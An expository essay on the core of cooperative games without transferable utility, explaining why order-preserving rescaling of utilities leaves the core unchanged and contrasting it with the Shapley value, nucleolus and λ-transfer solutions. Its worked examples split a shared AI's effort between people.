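# The core without transferable utility: choosing for many people without comparing their utilities

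## Utility scales, comparisons between people, and the core

A decision-maker who acts for several people, such as a city government or an AI system that many people share, has to choose between outcomes that those people rank differently. Economists describe what each person wants with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person likes more. Different people's numbers have no common unit, so adding them up to find the outcome with the largest total is meaningless.

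The core narrows the choice without adding up people's utilities. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of people can achieve by agreement. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Each member can judge whether they would be better off from their own ranking of the outcomes, so nobody has to say whose gain is larger.

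Engineers who automate the sharing of road space, water or grid capacity face this problem too. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Welfarist Control Design* that people get different amounts of utility from the same service, and that industry convention mostly determines how a system trades one person's interest against another's. A very popular convention is to add up everyone's costs. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that this treats a unit of cost to one person as equal to a unit of cost to any other. They connect such assumptions with bad results such as very long waits for ride-hails in remote areas.

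### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose a shared AI can give person 1 none, half or all of its effort, and person 1 prefers more. Here are three sets of utility numbers for that person. The last column is the average of "none" and "all", which is the expected utility of a fair coin flip between the two.

| Utility function | None | Half | All | Coin flip: none or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
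| 2u + 5 | 5 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| u² | 0 | 36 | 100 | 50 |

None, half and all are in the same order in every row. If the numbers are *ordinal* utilities, which record only how a person ranks outcomes, the three rows represent the same preferences. Any strictly increasing function of u, straight or curved, would also represent them. Replacing u with such a function is called a *monotone transformation*.

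With u, half the effort for certain (6) beats the coin flip (5), and with 2u + 5 it still does (17 against 15). With u² the flip wins, 50 to 36, so the last row describes somebody with a different attitude to risk. *Cardinal* utilities record preferences over lotteries as well as over sure outcomes, which leaves much less freedom in the choice of numbers. By the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Kaneko and Wooders set out in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, a person whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function whose expected value ranks those lotteries. The only other functions that do this are obtained from it by *affine rescaling*, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

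Cardinal numbers also make differences meaningful. In the first row, going from none to half is worth 6 and going from half to all is worth 4. John Harsanyi, in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), shows that a statement of this kind is algebraically the same as a statement about gambles. Here, the first step is worth more than the second exactly when the person prefers half for certain to the coin flip, which one could find out by offering them the choice. But this is still a comparison within a single person, and it doesn't connect the 6 with anybody else's 6.

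### A ladder of assumptions

An *interpersonal comparison* sets one person's utility level, gain or loss against another's. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) applies an invariance test to such comparisons, under which a statement about utilities is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same however the numbers are rewritten, provided the rewriting preserves the underlying facts. Stronger assumptions about the facts permit fewer rewritings, so more statements pass the test. In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility, φᵢ is any strictly increasing function, and a and aᵢ are positive numbers.

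| Assumption | Permitted rewriting | Comparisons between people that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | φᵢ(uᵢ), a separate function for each person | None |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, separate constants for each person | None |
| Cardinal, common unit | auᵢ + bᵢ, the same a for everybody | Gains and losses |
| Cardinal, common unit and zero | auᵢ, the same a for everybody | Gains and losses, levels, and who is above or below zero |

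The third row adds a common unit. Suppose each person's utility is 0 for none of the AI's effort, 6 for half and 10 for all. An even split totals 12 and giving everything to one person totals 10, so a decision-maker who maximises the sum splits evenly. If person 2's numbers are multiplied by ten, the even split totals 66 and giving everything to person 2 totals 100, so the recommendation changes. Under either of the "no comparison" assumptions, this multiplication only relabels person 2's utilities. A common unit rules out multiplying only person 2's numbers, so the sum becomes meaningful. Adding a constant to person 2's numbers doesn't change the recommendation, because it raises every total by the same amount. Utilitarianism therefore needs comparisons of gains and losses but not of levels, as Harsanyi says.

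Maximin, the rule that favours the outcome whose worst-off person is best off, requires comparing people's utility levels. Purely ordinal numbers are enough if the same monotone transformation applies to everybody, an assumption outside the ladder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives prioritarianism as a rule that needs the information in the bottom row. Prioritarianism adds up a concave function of each person's utility, such as the square root, so that gains to the badly off count for more. Shifting everybody's numbers up by the same constant can change its ranking.

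Which row applies depends partly on evidence and partly on policy. Shilov and colleagues list obstacles to getting the evidence, including costs that nobody can estimate well and self-reported costs that people may exaggerate. But a designer may decide that some differences between people should not count, whatever the evidence. One of their examples is whether a traffic protocol should give priority to vehicles that have already been delayed.

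### Refusing and accepting comparisons

Many economists stay in the top two rows on principle. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection gives nobody access to another mind. List quotes his conclusion that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." Kenneth Arrow goes further in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* and assumes that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics, even for one person. On that view a ranking completely describes someone's tastes, and Arrow built his impossibility theorem about combining rankings on it. Defenders of refusing comparisons know that the refusal has a drawback. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, grants that large parts of economics do not need comparisons, but argues that they are needed for questions of equality and distribution.

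Harsanyi thought the refusal to compare people's utilities came from confusing fallible judgements with meaningless ones. Someone with a spare concert ticket usually has some idea which friend would enjoy it most. In Harsanyi's account, people's utility functions differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If psychological laws connect those causes to the utility a person gets from a given situation, the laws are the same for everybody, so we can in principle apply them to any person's characteristics and circumstances and compare the results. We know these laws badly, so our estimates will often be wrong, above all for people from very different backgrounds, but they would still be meaningful. Harsanyi did admit hard cases, such as an observer left cold by very esoteric abstract art, who may have no way to tell whether its admirers greatly enjoy it or deceive themselves.

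List's position lies between the two. He agrees with the sceptics that the evidence fits many incompatible ways of scaling one person's utility against another's, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He draws an analogy with translation, where what speakers say also fits several schemes and long-standing convention picks one. For utility, a society could fix the scale by assuming a set connection between utility and something observable, or by giving certain states of affairs a moral significance that holds across people. That seems logically right to me, but it moves the argument to the convention, which somebody then has to defend to the people it disadvantages.

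The philosopher Daniel Hausman attacked the problem from another side in 1995, by asking what follows if a person's well-being simply *is* the satisfaction of their preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, lays out his argument in three steps:

1. The only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, which assigns 1 to the top of everybody's utility function and 0 to the bottom.
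2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. A theory of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable.

Hausman concludes that well-being cannot be preference satisfaction. The first step assumes that a person at the bottom of their ranking has no preferences satisfied, and nobody can have fewer satisfied than that. The rule also needs a scale with a top and a bottom, which ordinal and unbounded cardinal utilities do not provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the unfairness with a modest eater content with cheap food and another person whom only caviar satisfies. The rule counts the two as equally well off when each has what they want. Weintraub rejects Hausman's case for the first step and adds that the third step, if correct, would also count against other plausible theories of the good.

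Hausman's conclusion is about well-being, so preferences can still describe what people would choose or agree to, and the core uses them only for that. Someone who agrees with Robbins can therefore use the core, and so can someone who agrees with Harsanyi but distrusts the available estimates.

### Games, blocking and the core

Let N be the set of all people involved and S any non-empty group of them. A cooperative game describes what each group can secure for its own members. Such games have two standard forms.

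A game with *transferable utility* (TU) assigns each group S a number v(S), the largest total payoff its members can reach together. They can divide that total in any way, so a list of payoffs aᵢ is feasible for S whenever its sum is at most v(S). Kaneko and Wooders separate two conditions behind this definition. Each person's utility must equal the value they place on the outcome plus the money they receive, so that an extra unit of money always adds the same amount of utility, and the rules must allow people to pay one another.

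A game with *non-transferable utility* (NTU) needs neither condition. In place of one number, each group has a set V(S), which contains every list of utilities, one for each member, that the group can secure for itself. A TU game is the special case

V(S) = {a : the sum of aᵢ over the members of S is at most v(S)}.

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) points out that V(S) assumes people outside the group cannot stop it from reaching the payoffs listed there. A group's *fallback* is what it can count on without the others' agreement, and whoever sets up the game has to specify it.

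A group *blocks* an outcome if it can secure something that all its members prefer. In symbols, S blocks a if V(S) contains some b with bᵢ > aᵢ for every i in S. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no group blocks:

C(N, V) = {a in V(N) : no group S blocks a}.

In a TU game, payoffs are in the core if they are feasible for N and give the members of every group S a total of at least v(S). Each comparison in the definition of blocking is between what person i would get and what i gets now. Kaneko and Wooders therefore conclude that the core involves no interpersonal comparisons. Any order-preserving change to a person's utility scale leaves the same outcomes in the core.

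One of their voting examples shows how much the choice between the two forms can matter. Three people decide by majority between options x and y. Option x is worth 10 each to persons 1 and 2 and nothing to person 3, while y is worth 15 to person 3 and nothing to the others. Without payments, persons 1 and 2 choose x, no majority can do better for all its members, and x is the only option in the core. With payments, person 3 can offer person 1 a payment of 12 to vote for y, which leaves person 3 with 3 and makes both better off than under x. Persons 1 and 2 can get 20 between them, and person 3 can get 15 with either one. Persons 1 and 2 can therefore block any outcome that doesn't give them the whole 20, which leaves person 3 with nothing. Person 3 can then block with either of them unless each gets at least 15. The core is empty because 20 is not enough to give them both 15.

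### Sharing an AI's effort

A smaller example is enough for most questions about utility scales. Two people share an AI. A fraction x of its effort goes to person 1 and 1 − x goes to person 2, where x ranges from 0 to 1. Each person cares only about getting more of the AI's effort. Without an agreement, the AI works for neither, so each person's fallback is zero effort.

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two people's utilities from the effort they receive. The game is then:

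- V({1}) = {a₁ : a₁ ≤ u₁(0)}
- V({2}) = {a₂ : a₂ ≤ u₂(0)}
- V({1, 2}) = {(a₁, a₂) : a₁ ≤ u₁(x) and a₂ ≤ u₂(1 − x) for some x from 0 to 1}

The core is every x from 0 to 1, because no group blocks any split. Person 1 alone can secure only zero effort, which is never better than a share of x, and the same goes for person 2. The two together can move to a different split, but any such move gives one of them less, so they never both prefer it.

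The core excludes plans that waste effort. If the AI gave 40% of its effort to person 1 and 50% to person 2 and left the rest unused, the pair would block that plan with a split of 45% and 55%. Every plan that uses all the effort is in the core, including the even split and the two splits that give one person everything and leave the other with exactly the fallback.

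## Why relabelling utilities leaves the core unchanged

The claim that order-preserving changes to people's utility scales leave the core's outcomes alone has a short proof. Give each person i a strictly increasing function fᵢ, which means that fᵢ(s) > fᵢ(t) exactly when s > t. Different people can have different functions. Apply them, coordinate by coordinate, to everything each group can secure. The new game is

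W(S) = {the list of fᵢ(aᵢ) for i in S : a is in V(S)}.

Write f(a) for the relabelled version of a list a.

1. Suppose group S blocks a in the old game. Then V(S) contains some b with bᵢ > aᵢ for every i in S.
2. Each fᵢ is strictly increasing, so fᵢ(bᵢ) > fᵢ(aᵢ) for every i in S. The relabelled b is in W(S), so S blocks f(a) in the new game.
3. Now suppose S blocks f(a) in the new game. Everything in W(S) is the relabelled version of something in V(S), so V(S) contains some b with fᵢ(bᵢ) > fᵢ(aᵢ) for every i in S. That is possible only if bᵢ > aᵢ, so S already blocked a in the old game.

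A group therefore has an improvement in the new game exactly when it had one in the old game. Since f(a) is feasible for everybody in W exactly when a was feasible in V, the core of the new game is the old core with new labels:

C(N, W) = {f(a) : a is in C(N, V)}.

Relabelling utilities does change the numbers in the core. If an even split of an AI's effort gives two people utilities of 6 and 6, and we square the second person's utility, the same split becomes 6 and 36. Game theorists call the payoff vectors *covariant* because they change with the utility scales. They call the outcomes behind those vectors *invariant*, and *ordinal invariance* refers to these outcomes.

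The core can also be defined without utility numbers. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, give each group a set of outcomes it can enforce and each person a preference relation over outcomes. Blocking then works as before. The preferences only have to be free of cycles, so a person may be unable to rank some pairs of outcomes. The idea is almost as old as the theory. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, cite a 1953 abstract by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik on games with ordinal utilities.

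### A check with three people

Suppose three people must choose one of four plans, A to D, for a shared AI. Any person or pair can refuse and use a smaller system instead. We cube person 1's utility, take the base-2 logarithm of person 2's and multiply person 3's by ten.

| Plan | Person 1 (cube) | Person 2 (logarithm) | Person 3 (times ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 → 27 | 8 → 3 | 2 → 20 |
| B | 2 → 8 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 40 |
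| C | 5 → 125 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 30 |
| D | 2 → 8 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 10 |

The next table gives what each group can secure, in the old and the new numbers, and the plans it blocks.

| Group | Can secure (old) | Can secure (new) | Blocks (old) | Blocks (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| {2} | 2 | 1 | C | C |
| {3} | 1 | 10 | – | – |
| {1, 2} | 2, 4 | 8, 2 | – | – |
| {1, 3} | 3, 2 | 27, 20 | D | D |
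| {2, 3} | 4, 3 | 2, 30 | – | – |
| {1, 2, 3} | any of A to D | any of A to D | D | D |

The core is {A, B} both times. Person 2 would rather be alone than accept C, and everybody prefers A to D.

Relabelling does change which plan has the largest total utility. It is A in the old numbers, with 13, and C in the new ones, with 155. Person 2 would refuse C.

Plan B and the pair {2, 3} show why relabelling utilities doesn't change the core. If the pair left, person 2 would go from 2 to 4 and person 3 would drop from 4 to 3. In the old numbers the gain is twice the loss, and in the new ones (1 to 2, and 40 to 30) the loss is ten times the gain. Neither ratio affects the core. Person 3 would lose on either scale, so the pair doesn't block plan B.

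### What the proof needs

The proof requires each group to have the same feasible outcomes before and after the relabelling. If an analyst cubes everybody's utility but still assumes that each group can divide a fixed total, the groups' options have changed and the theorem no longer applies. Lotteries also need care, because a curved transformation can reverse a preference between them, as in the coin-flip example.

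The functions must also be *strictly* increasing, so that relabelling keeps every distinction people make. Suppose a survey records person 3's satisfaction on a coarse scale that gives utilities of 1 and 2 the same score. Every group that blocks D raises person 3's utility from 1 to 2, but the survey does not show this gain. D then joins the core, although all three people prefer A to D.

Apart from comparing bᵢ with aᵢ for each person, the proof needs nothing else: no zero point, no smooth functions and no convex V(S). (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)

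This last freedom matters because curved transformations can destroy convexity. If the utility of each of the two people who share an AI's effort equals their share, the feasible utilities are everything on or below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is a convex set. Cubing both utilities leaves the two ends where they were but moves the even split to (⅛, ⅛), far below the midpoint (½, ½). Reaching that midpoint would take about 159% of the AI's effort, so the set is no longer convex. The core is still every split that uses all the effort.

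*Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2014) points out that Aumann and Peleg's classical definition of an NTU game required convexity. Under that definition, relabelling utilities can turn a game into something that no longer counts as one. Greco and colleagues drop the requirement because many real problems don't meet it. In their example, three brothers divide €7.90 in small coins, so the possible divisions are isolated points. The definition of the core still applies there without modification.

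### Which existence conditions survive

A core can be empty, and game theorists have looked for conditions that rule this out. Only some of these conditions are ordinally invariant.

The best known of these use *balanced* families of groups. A family is balanced if each person can divide one unit of time among their groups in the family, with all members of a group spending the same amount of time in it. For instance, the three pairs among three people are balanced because each person can spend half their time in each of their two pairs. We write λ(S) for the time each member spends in group S.

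By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core of a game with transferable utility is non-empty exactly when, for every balanced family with weights λ(S), the sum of λ(S)v(S) is at most v(N). In the earlier voting game with payments, the pairs could get 20, 15 and 15. Half of each adds up to 25, but all three people together could get only 20, so the core is empty. This test multiplies utilities by weights and adds them across people, so it makes no sense for ordinal utilities.

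Herbert Scarf's 1967 condition for NTU games uses the same balanced families without summing utilities. It requires that, for any balanced family and any list of utilities, one for each person, if every group in the family can secure its own members' part of the list, then everybody together can achieve the whole list. The weights only determine which families to test and never multiply a utility. A monotone transformation relabels both the lists that the groups can secure and the lists that everybody can achieve, so a game that meets the condition still meets it afterwards.

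Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, compare the two conditions and note that Scarf's is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-person example above, person 1 alone can secure 1, while persons 2 and 3 together can secure 4 and 3. The groups {1} and {2, 3} form a balanced family, but no plan gives the three people at least 1, 4 and 3. Scarf's condition therefore fails, but A and B are still in the core.

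Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, closed this gap. They give each member of a group a separate weight, as Louis Billera had done in 1970, and let the weights depend on the utilities under discussion. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, independently developed a similar condition and interpret the weights as rates at which members can transfer utility to one another. Predtetchinski and Herings build their weights from weighted sums of utilities, so the particular weights depend on the utility scales. But suitable weights exist exactly when the core is non-empty, and no monotone transformation of the utilities can change whether it is.

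Trade illustrates why Scarf's condition holds. In *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley 1972), people can exchange and produce goods within any group. Given a balanced family of groups, Shapley builds a plan for everybody by giving each person a weighted average of the bundles they would receive in their various groups. He averages goods, which have physical units. The utility functions only have to be quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of bundles is at least as good as the worst bundle in it. Monotone transformations preserve this property but not ordinary concavity, which depends on the sizes of utility gains.

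Another family of conditions formalises the idea that larger groups have more to gain from cooperation. Csóka, Herings and colleagues (2010), in *Convex and Exact Games with Non-transferable Utility*, compare five versions, including these two:

- *Ordinal convexity*: if S and T can each secure their part of a list of utilities, then so can either the people in both groups or the people in at least one of them.
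- *Cardinal convexity*: if we add something S can secure to something T can secure, person by person, the result is also the sum of something the overlap can secure and something the combined group can secure.

Unlike ordinal convexity, cardinal convexity involves adding utilities, so a nonlinear transformation of one person's utility can make it fail. Suppose {1, 2} and {2, 3} can each produce 1, all three people together can produce 2, and every other group produces nothing. Each group can divide what it produces freely among its members. This game is both ordinally and cardinally convex. If we replace person 2's utility with its cube root, each of the two pairs can still give person 2 a utility of 1, and these add up to 2. But all three people together can give person 2 at most the cube root of 2, about 1.26, and person 2 alone adds nothing. Cardinal convexity therefore fails, although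 nobody's options or preferences have changed.

Ordinal convexity guarantees a non-empty core. Cardinal convexity does so if V(N) is a convex set, as Peleg and Sudhölter (2015) report in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*. This condition on V(N) is necessary, since *A cardinal convex game with empty core* (2016) gives a counterexample without it. The cardinal theorem may therefore apply to a situation under one set of utility scales but not another. It can still be useful, because one suitable set of scales is enough to show that the core is non-empty.

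The condition that Ishikawa and Nakamura use depends only on which groups can enforce which outcomes. For each outcome, we pick one group that can enforce it. If the number of outcomes is finite, the core is non-empty for all possible preferences exactly when the picked groups share at least one member, whichever groups we pick. Under majority rule with three voters and two options, any two majorities share a member, so the core is never empty. With three options, we can pick {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, which have no member in common, so the core is empty for some preferences. Yannelis (1985), in *On Cores of Weakly Balanced Games Without Ordered Preferences*, proves existence results for economies in which people's preferences need not form an ordering.

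### What singles out the core

Other solutions are ordinally invariant too. Kaneko and Wooders note that monotone transformations don't affect which outcomes are Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the three-person example, the Pareto optimal outcomes are A, B and C.

The *stable set* of von Neumann and Morgenstern also uses only preferences and feasibility. One outcome dominates another if some group prefers it and can secure its own part of it. A stable set contains only outcomes that give each person at least their fallback. No outcome in the set dominates another in the set, and any excluded outcome that meets the fallback condition must be dominated by one in the set. Here {A, B} is a stable set, since A dominates D through {1, 3} and C gives person 2 less than the fallback. A 1986 result of Bezalel Peleg shows that the core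 of every ordinal convex game is a stable set.

An axiomatization of the core is a list of properties that a solution might have, with a proof that only the core has them all. Peleg gave one for NTU games in 1985, based on consistency between a game and smaller games derived from it. Hans Keiding gave another in 1986 that does not use consistency. One of its axioms, antimonotonicity, requires that if smaller groups lose some of their options and the full group keeps all of its own, every outcome that the solution selected before remains selected.

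Bhattacharya (2025), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, proves three new results for a wider class of games than Peleg's. In the first, four axioms single out the core:

- *Pareto optimality*: the full group cannot make everybody better off than under a selected outcome.
- *Non-emptiness for one person*: in a one-person game, the solution selects something.
- *Strong secession consistency*: suppose the solution selects x and everybody outside S then leaves. If S can secure its part of x alone, it may renegotiate using all of V(S), and if it can't, it keeps what x gave it. Smaller groups have their usual options. The solution must still select S's part of x.
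- *The converse*: if x is Pareto optimal and the solution selects every smaller group's part of x in this way, it selects x.

Suppose S could block a selected outcome x. If everyone else left, secession consistency would require the solution to select S's part of x, even though S would have an option that all its members prefer. That would violate Pareto optimality, so the solution can select only core outcomes. The other two axioms ensure, by induction on the number of people, that it selects all of them. None of the four axioms involves utility scales, but anyone who accepts them must also accept ordinal invariance, without having to reject interpersonal comparisons first.

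Bhattacharya's third result is different because one of its six axioms compares people's utility levels. This axiom applies to groups that include everyone but one person. If the solution selects x for everybody and y for such a group on its own, the group's best-off member under x must have at least as much utility as its worst-off member under y. A two-person group with utilities of 1 and 1 under x and 2 and 2 under y fails this test. If we multiply the second person's utilities by ten, the same outcomes pass, because 10 is more than 2. The core satisfies the axiom on every scale, since if it failed, every member would prefer y and the group would block x. But anyone who rejects interpersonal comparisons has little reason to accept the axiom. The conclusion is also weaker, since the core is only the smallest solution that satisfies all six axioms.

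### Non-levelness

Peleg's 1985 theorem covers only games that satisfy *non-levelness*. Under this condition, if a group is at the limit of what it can secure and one member's utility falls, the group could then make all its members better off than they are after the fall. Bhattacharya objects that this introduces some transferability into games that are supposed to have none.

In one of his examples, a couple who pool their income satisfy non-levelness. If one partner's income falls by ε but the household can still reach the same total, they can share the missing ε and both gain. The condition fails in another example, where two people on a date each get the most pleasure it can offer. If one of them enjoys it less, the other's pleasure is already at its maximum and can't rise. Non-levelness also fails in *hedonic games*, where each person's payoff depends only on which group they join,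 and it can fail in voting.

Without non-levelness, the core can violate Peleg's consistency axiom. Suppose two people can get up to 2 each by cooperating and nothing alone. The payoffs (1, 2) are in the core because person 2 cannot gain and person 1 gets nothing alone, so no group can make all its members better off. Peleg's axiom then requires person 1's payoff of 1 to be in the core of a smaller game, where person 1 can still cooperate with person 2 as long as person 2 receives the agreed 2. But person 1 can get 2 in that game, so a payoff of 1 is not in its core. Bhattacharya's secession axiom avoids the problem because nobody can cooperate with people who have left.

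The problem could instead lie in the definition of blocking, since person 1 could do better than at (1, 2) without making person 2 worse off. A stricter core, in which a group can block when some members gain and none lose, excludes (1, 2). Under non-levelness the two definitions give the same core, and both are ordinally invariant.

Bhattacharya is right that non-levelness assumes some transferability, but it does not assume that utilities are comparable. It requires that a group can turn one member's loss into gains for the others, whatever the rate. A game that satisfies the condition still satisfies it after any continuous monotone transformation of each person's utility. A transferable-utility game also fixes the rate at one for one.

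## How transferable-utility and λ-transfer solutions use utility units

When people can pay one another, the core depends on the size of each person's utility numbers. In the majority vote from Kaneko and Wooders, x was worth 10 each to persons 1 and 2, y was worth 15 to person 3, and allowing payments made the core empty. The table gives the conditions for final payoffs a₁, a₂ and a₃ to be in the core, first with person 3's original value of 15 for y and then with 5.

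| Group | y is worth 15 to person 3 | y is worth 5 to person 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 20 | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 20 |
| {1, 2} | a₁ + a₂ ≥ 20 | a₁ + a₂ ≥ 20 |
| {1, 3} | a₁ + a₃ ≥ 15 | a₁ + a₃ ≥ 10 |
| {2, 3} | a₂ + a₃ ≥ 15 | a₂ + a₃ ≥ 10 |
| Each person alone | aᵢ ≥ 0 | aᵢ ≥ 0 |

No payoffs meet all the conditions in the first column. In the second column, persons 1 and 3 together get 10 from x and 5 from y, and so do persons 2 and 3. Persons 1 and 2 must still get the whole 20, which leaves person 3 with nothing, but persons 1 and 2 now need only 10 each. The core is therefore the single point (10, 10, 0), where x wins and there are no transfers. The core becomes empty if y is worth more than 10 to person 3.

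Tripling person 3's utility from 5 to 15 doesn't change how they rank the two options or lotteries between them. Without payments, the core is {x} in both cases. But if people can pay one another, the core has one outcome when the utility is 5 and is empty when it is 15.

### Willingness to pay

This sensitivity makes it look as if the core with transferable utility compares one person's satisfaction with another's. Kaneko and Wooders reply that the numbers in such a game are not free for the analyst to rescale. The game assumes *quasi-linear* utility, which has the form

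Uᵢ(x, m) = uᵢ(x) + m,

where m is the money person i receives, or a negative number if they pay. The difference uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) is then the most that person i would pay to get y instead of x. If person 3's number for y is 15, this person would pay up to 15 for it. Changing the 15 to 5 describes somebody who would refuse to pay 12, so it changes the facts and not just the labels. The only harmless change to uᵢ is to add a constant.

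Ordinal preferences over combinations of options and payments are enough here. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, separates two assumptions. One is that the rate at which a person trades money for other goods does not depend on how much money they have. The other is that each extra unit of money adds the same amount of utility. The first permits any monotone transformation of the whole sum uᵢ + m, while the second permits only affine ones. The core needs only the first. For example, squaring the whole sum for someone whose payoff is always positive would not change how they rank combinations of options and payments, so the core would stay the same.

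So the core with transferable utility compares amounts of money, which may be a poor measure of welfare. People with higher incomes can usually pay more for the same thing. If person 3 became richer, their willingness to pay for y might rise from 5 to 15 even though y did them no more good than before. Assuming quasi-linear utility rules out such income effects. Kaneko and Wooders defend this assumption as an approximation for people whose incomes are large compared with the payments, but they also say that income effects are central to questions of fair distribution. The assumption is therefore least reliable for decisions about fair distribution.

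### The Shapley value and the nucleolus

Other solutions for games with transferable utility use the numbers more heavily. The *Shapley value* imagines that people join the group in a random order and that each receives the amount they add to its total. Person i gets the average over all n! orders:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)].

In the vote with y worth 15, person 3 adds 15 when they arrive second and nothing when they arrive first or last. They arrive second a third of the time, so their value is 5, and persons 1 and 2 split the remaining 15 equally.

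The *nucleolus* is the list of payoffs that makes the largest dissatisfaction of any group as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. The dissatisfaction of a group S is v(S) minus its members' total payoff. With y worth 15, every pair gets 3⅓ less under the nucleolus than it could get alone.

| Solution | y is worth 15 to person 3 | y is worth 5 to person 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | empty | (10, 10, 0) |
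| Shapley value | (7½, 7½, 5) | (8⅓, 8⅓, 3⅓) |
| Nucleolus | (8⅓, 8⅓, 3⅓) | (10, 10, 0) |

The nucleolus is always in the core if the core is non-empty, so it can be used to choose an outcome from the core. The Shapley value can be outside the core, as in the right-hand column, where it gives persons 1 and 2 a total of 16⅔ although they could get 20 by themselves.

We decide whether a group blocks by comparing what it can get with what it has. The nucleolus also requires comparisons between groups, since it counts a shortfall of 3⅓ for persons 1 and 2 as equal to one of 3⅓ for persons 1 and 3. Kaneko and Wooders suspect that people accept this because comparing sums of money is familiar, and they object that familiarity does not explain what the comparison means. They find the Shapley value less problematic. If people really arrived in random order and collected what they added, the value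 would be each person's own expected payment, and it would be enough to assume that everybody is risk-neutral about money. But the original game contains no such procedure.

### The λ-transfer procedure

The Shapley value adds and subtracts group totals, and a game without transferable utility has no totals. In the 1960s Lloyd Shapley found a way to apply it anyway. His *λ-transfer value* introduces imaginary transfers and then keeps only the results that don't need them:

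1. Give each person i a positive weight λᵢ.
2. Pretend that people can transfer weighted utility one for one. Each group then has a total, v_λ(S) = max {Σ λᵢaᵢ : a is in V(S)}, where the sum runs over the members of S.
3. Calculate the Shapley value φ of this game.
4. Return to the original units by dividing each person's φᵢ by λᵢ.
5. If the resulting utilities are in V(N), people can reach them without any transfers, and they are a λ-transfer value. If not, try other weights.

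Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, compare the weights to exchange rates, which come out of the game in much the way that market-clearing prices come out of an economy. Shapley proved that suitable weights exist under standard conditions, though a game can have several λ-transfer values. (The *inner core* uses the same kind of weights, with the core in place of the Shapley value.)

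Suppose the two people who share an AI's effort have utilities equal to their shares, x and 1 − x. Each can secure 0 alone. Together, they can achieve a weighted total equal to the larger of λ₁ and λ₂ by giving all the effort to the person with the larger weight. The Shapley value divides this total equally. With weights of 1 and 1, each person gets ½, which an even split of the effort provides. With weights of 2 and 1, the total is 2 and each person gets 1 in weighted units, which means utilities of ½ and 1. That would take 150% of the AI's effort, so these weights don't give a solution. Only equal weights do, and the solution is x = ½.

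Multiplying person 2's utility by ten leaves the result at x = ½, even though the procedure adds utilities across people. Equal weights no longer work, because the total is 10 and person 1's half would be a utility of 5, when the most they can have is 1. But weights of 10 and 1 also give a total of 10, and dividing each half by that person's weight gives utilities of ½ and 5, which the even split provides. The result also stays the same under any separate affine rescaling, because the weights offset the change of scale and an added constant raises that person's fallback and final utility by the same amount.

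The weights cannot absorb a curved transformation. Suppose person 2's utility is √(1 − x) instead. The selected split has to meet two conditions:

- Both people gain equally in weighted units: λ₁x = λ₂√(1 − x).
- No other split has a larger weighted sum: λ₁ = λ₂ / (2√(1 − x)).

Substituting the second into the first gives x = 2(1 − x), so x = ⅔. Person 2 ranks all splits as before but now gets a third of the AI's effort instead of half. If the utilities are cardinal, the square root means that person 2 is more cautious about risk, and they get less of the AI's effort because of this caution.

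For two people, the λ-transfer value is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. At that point, a small change in the split raises one person's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's, and these percentages do not depend on the units of utility. Shubik similarly observes that once everyone's scale has a fixed zero, we can say that one bundle of goods is worth twice as much as another to one person and four times as much to someone else, without comparing the two people. But taking the square root of one person's gains halves small percentage changes in them, so the solution moves.

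Some curved transformations leave the procedure without a result. If we cube both people's utilities, every choice of weights requires a utility of at least ½ for each person, which no split can provide. The procedure works again if the AI can use a lottery, because flipping a coin to decide who gets everything gives each person an expected utility of ½.

### Harsanyi's solution

John Harsanyi had already proposed a different extension of the Shapley value in 1959 and 1963. Where Shapley credits every group with the total it could reach if transfers were possible, Harsanyi credits a group only with payoffs that it can really secure. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the construction. It works upwards from single people to larger groups. Each group S pays all its members the same dividend d(S) in weighted units, on top of the dividends they collect from smaller groups, and the dividend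 is just large enough to bring S to the limit of V(S). Person i's payoff in group S is therefore given by

λᵢaᵢ(S) = Σ d(T), summed over all groups T within S that contain i.

For any weights, this construction produces feasible payoffs for everybody. These payoffs must also maximise the weighted sum over V(N), and they do so only for some weights. Hart describes the result as both egalitarian and utilitarian under the same weights.

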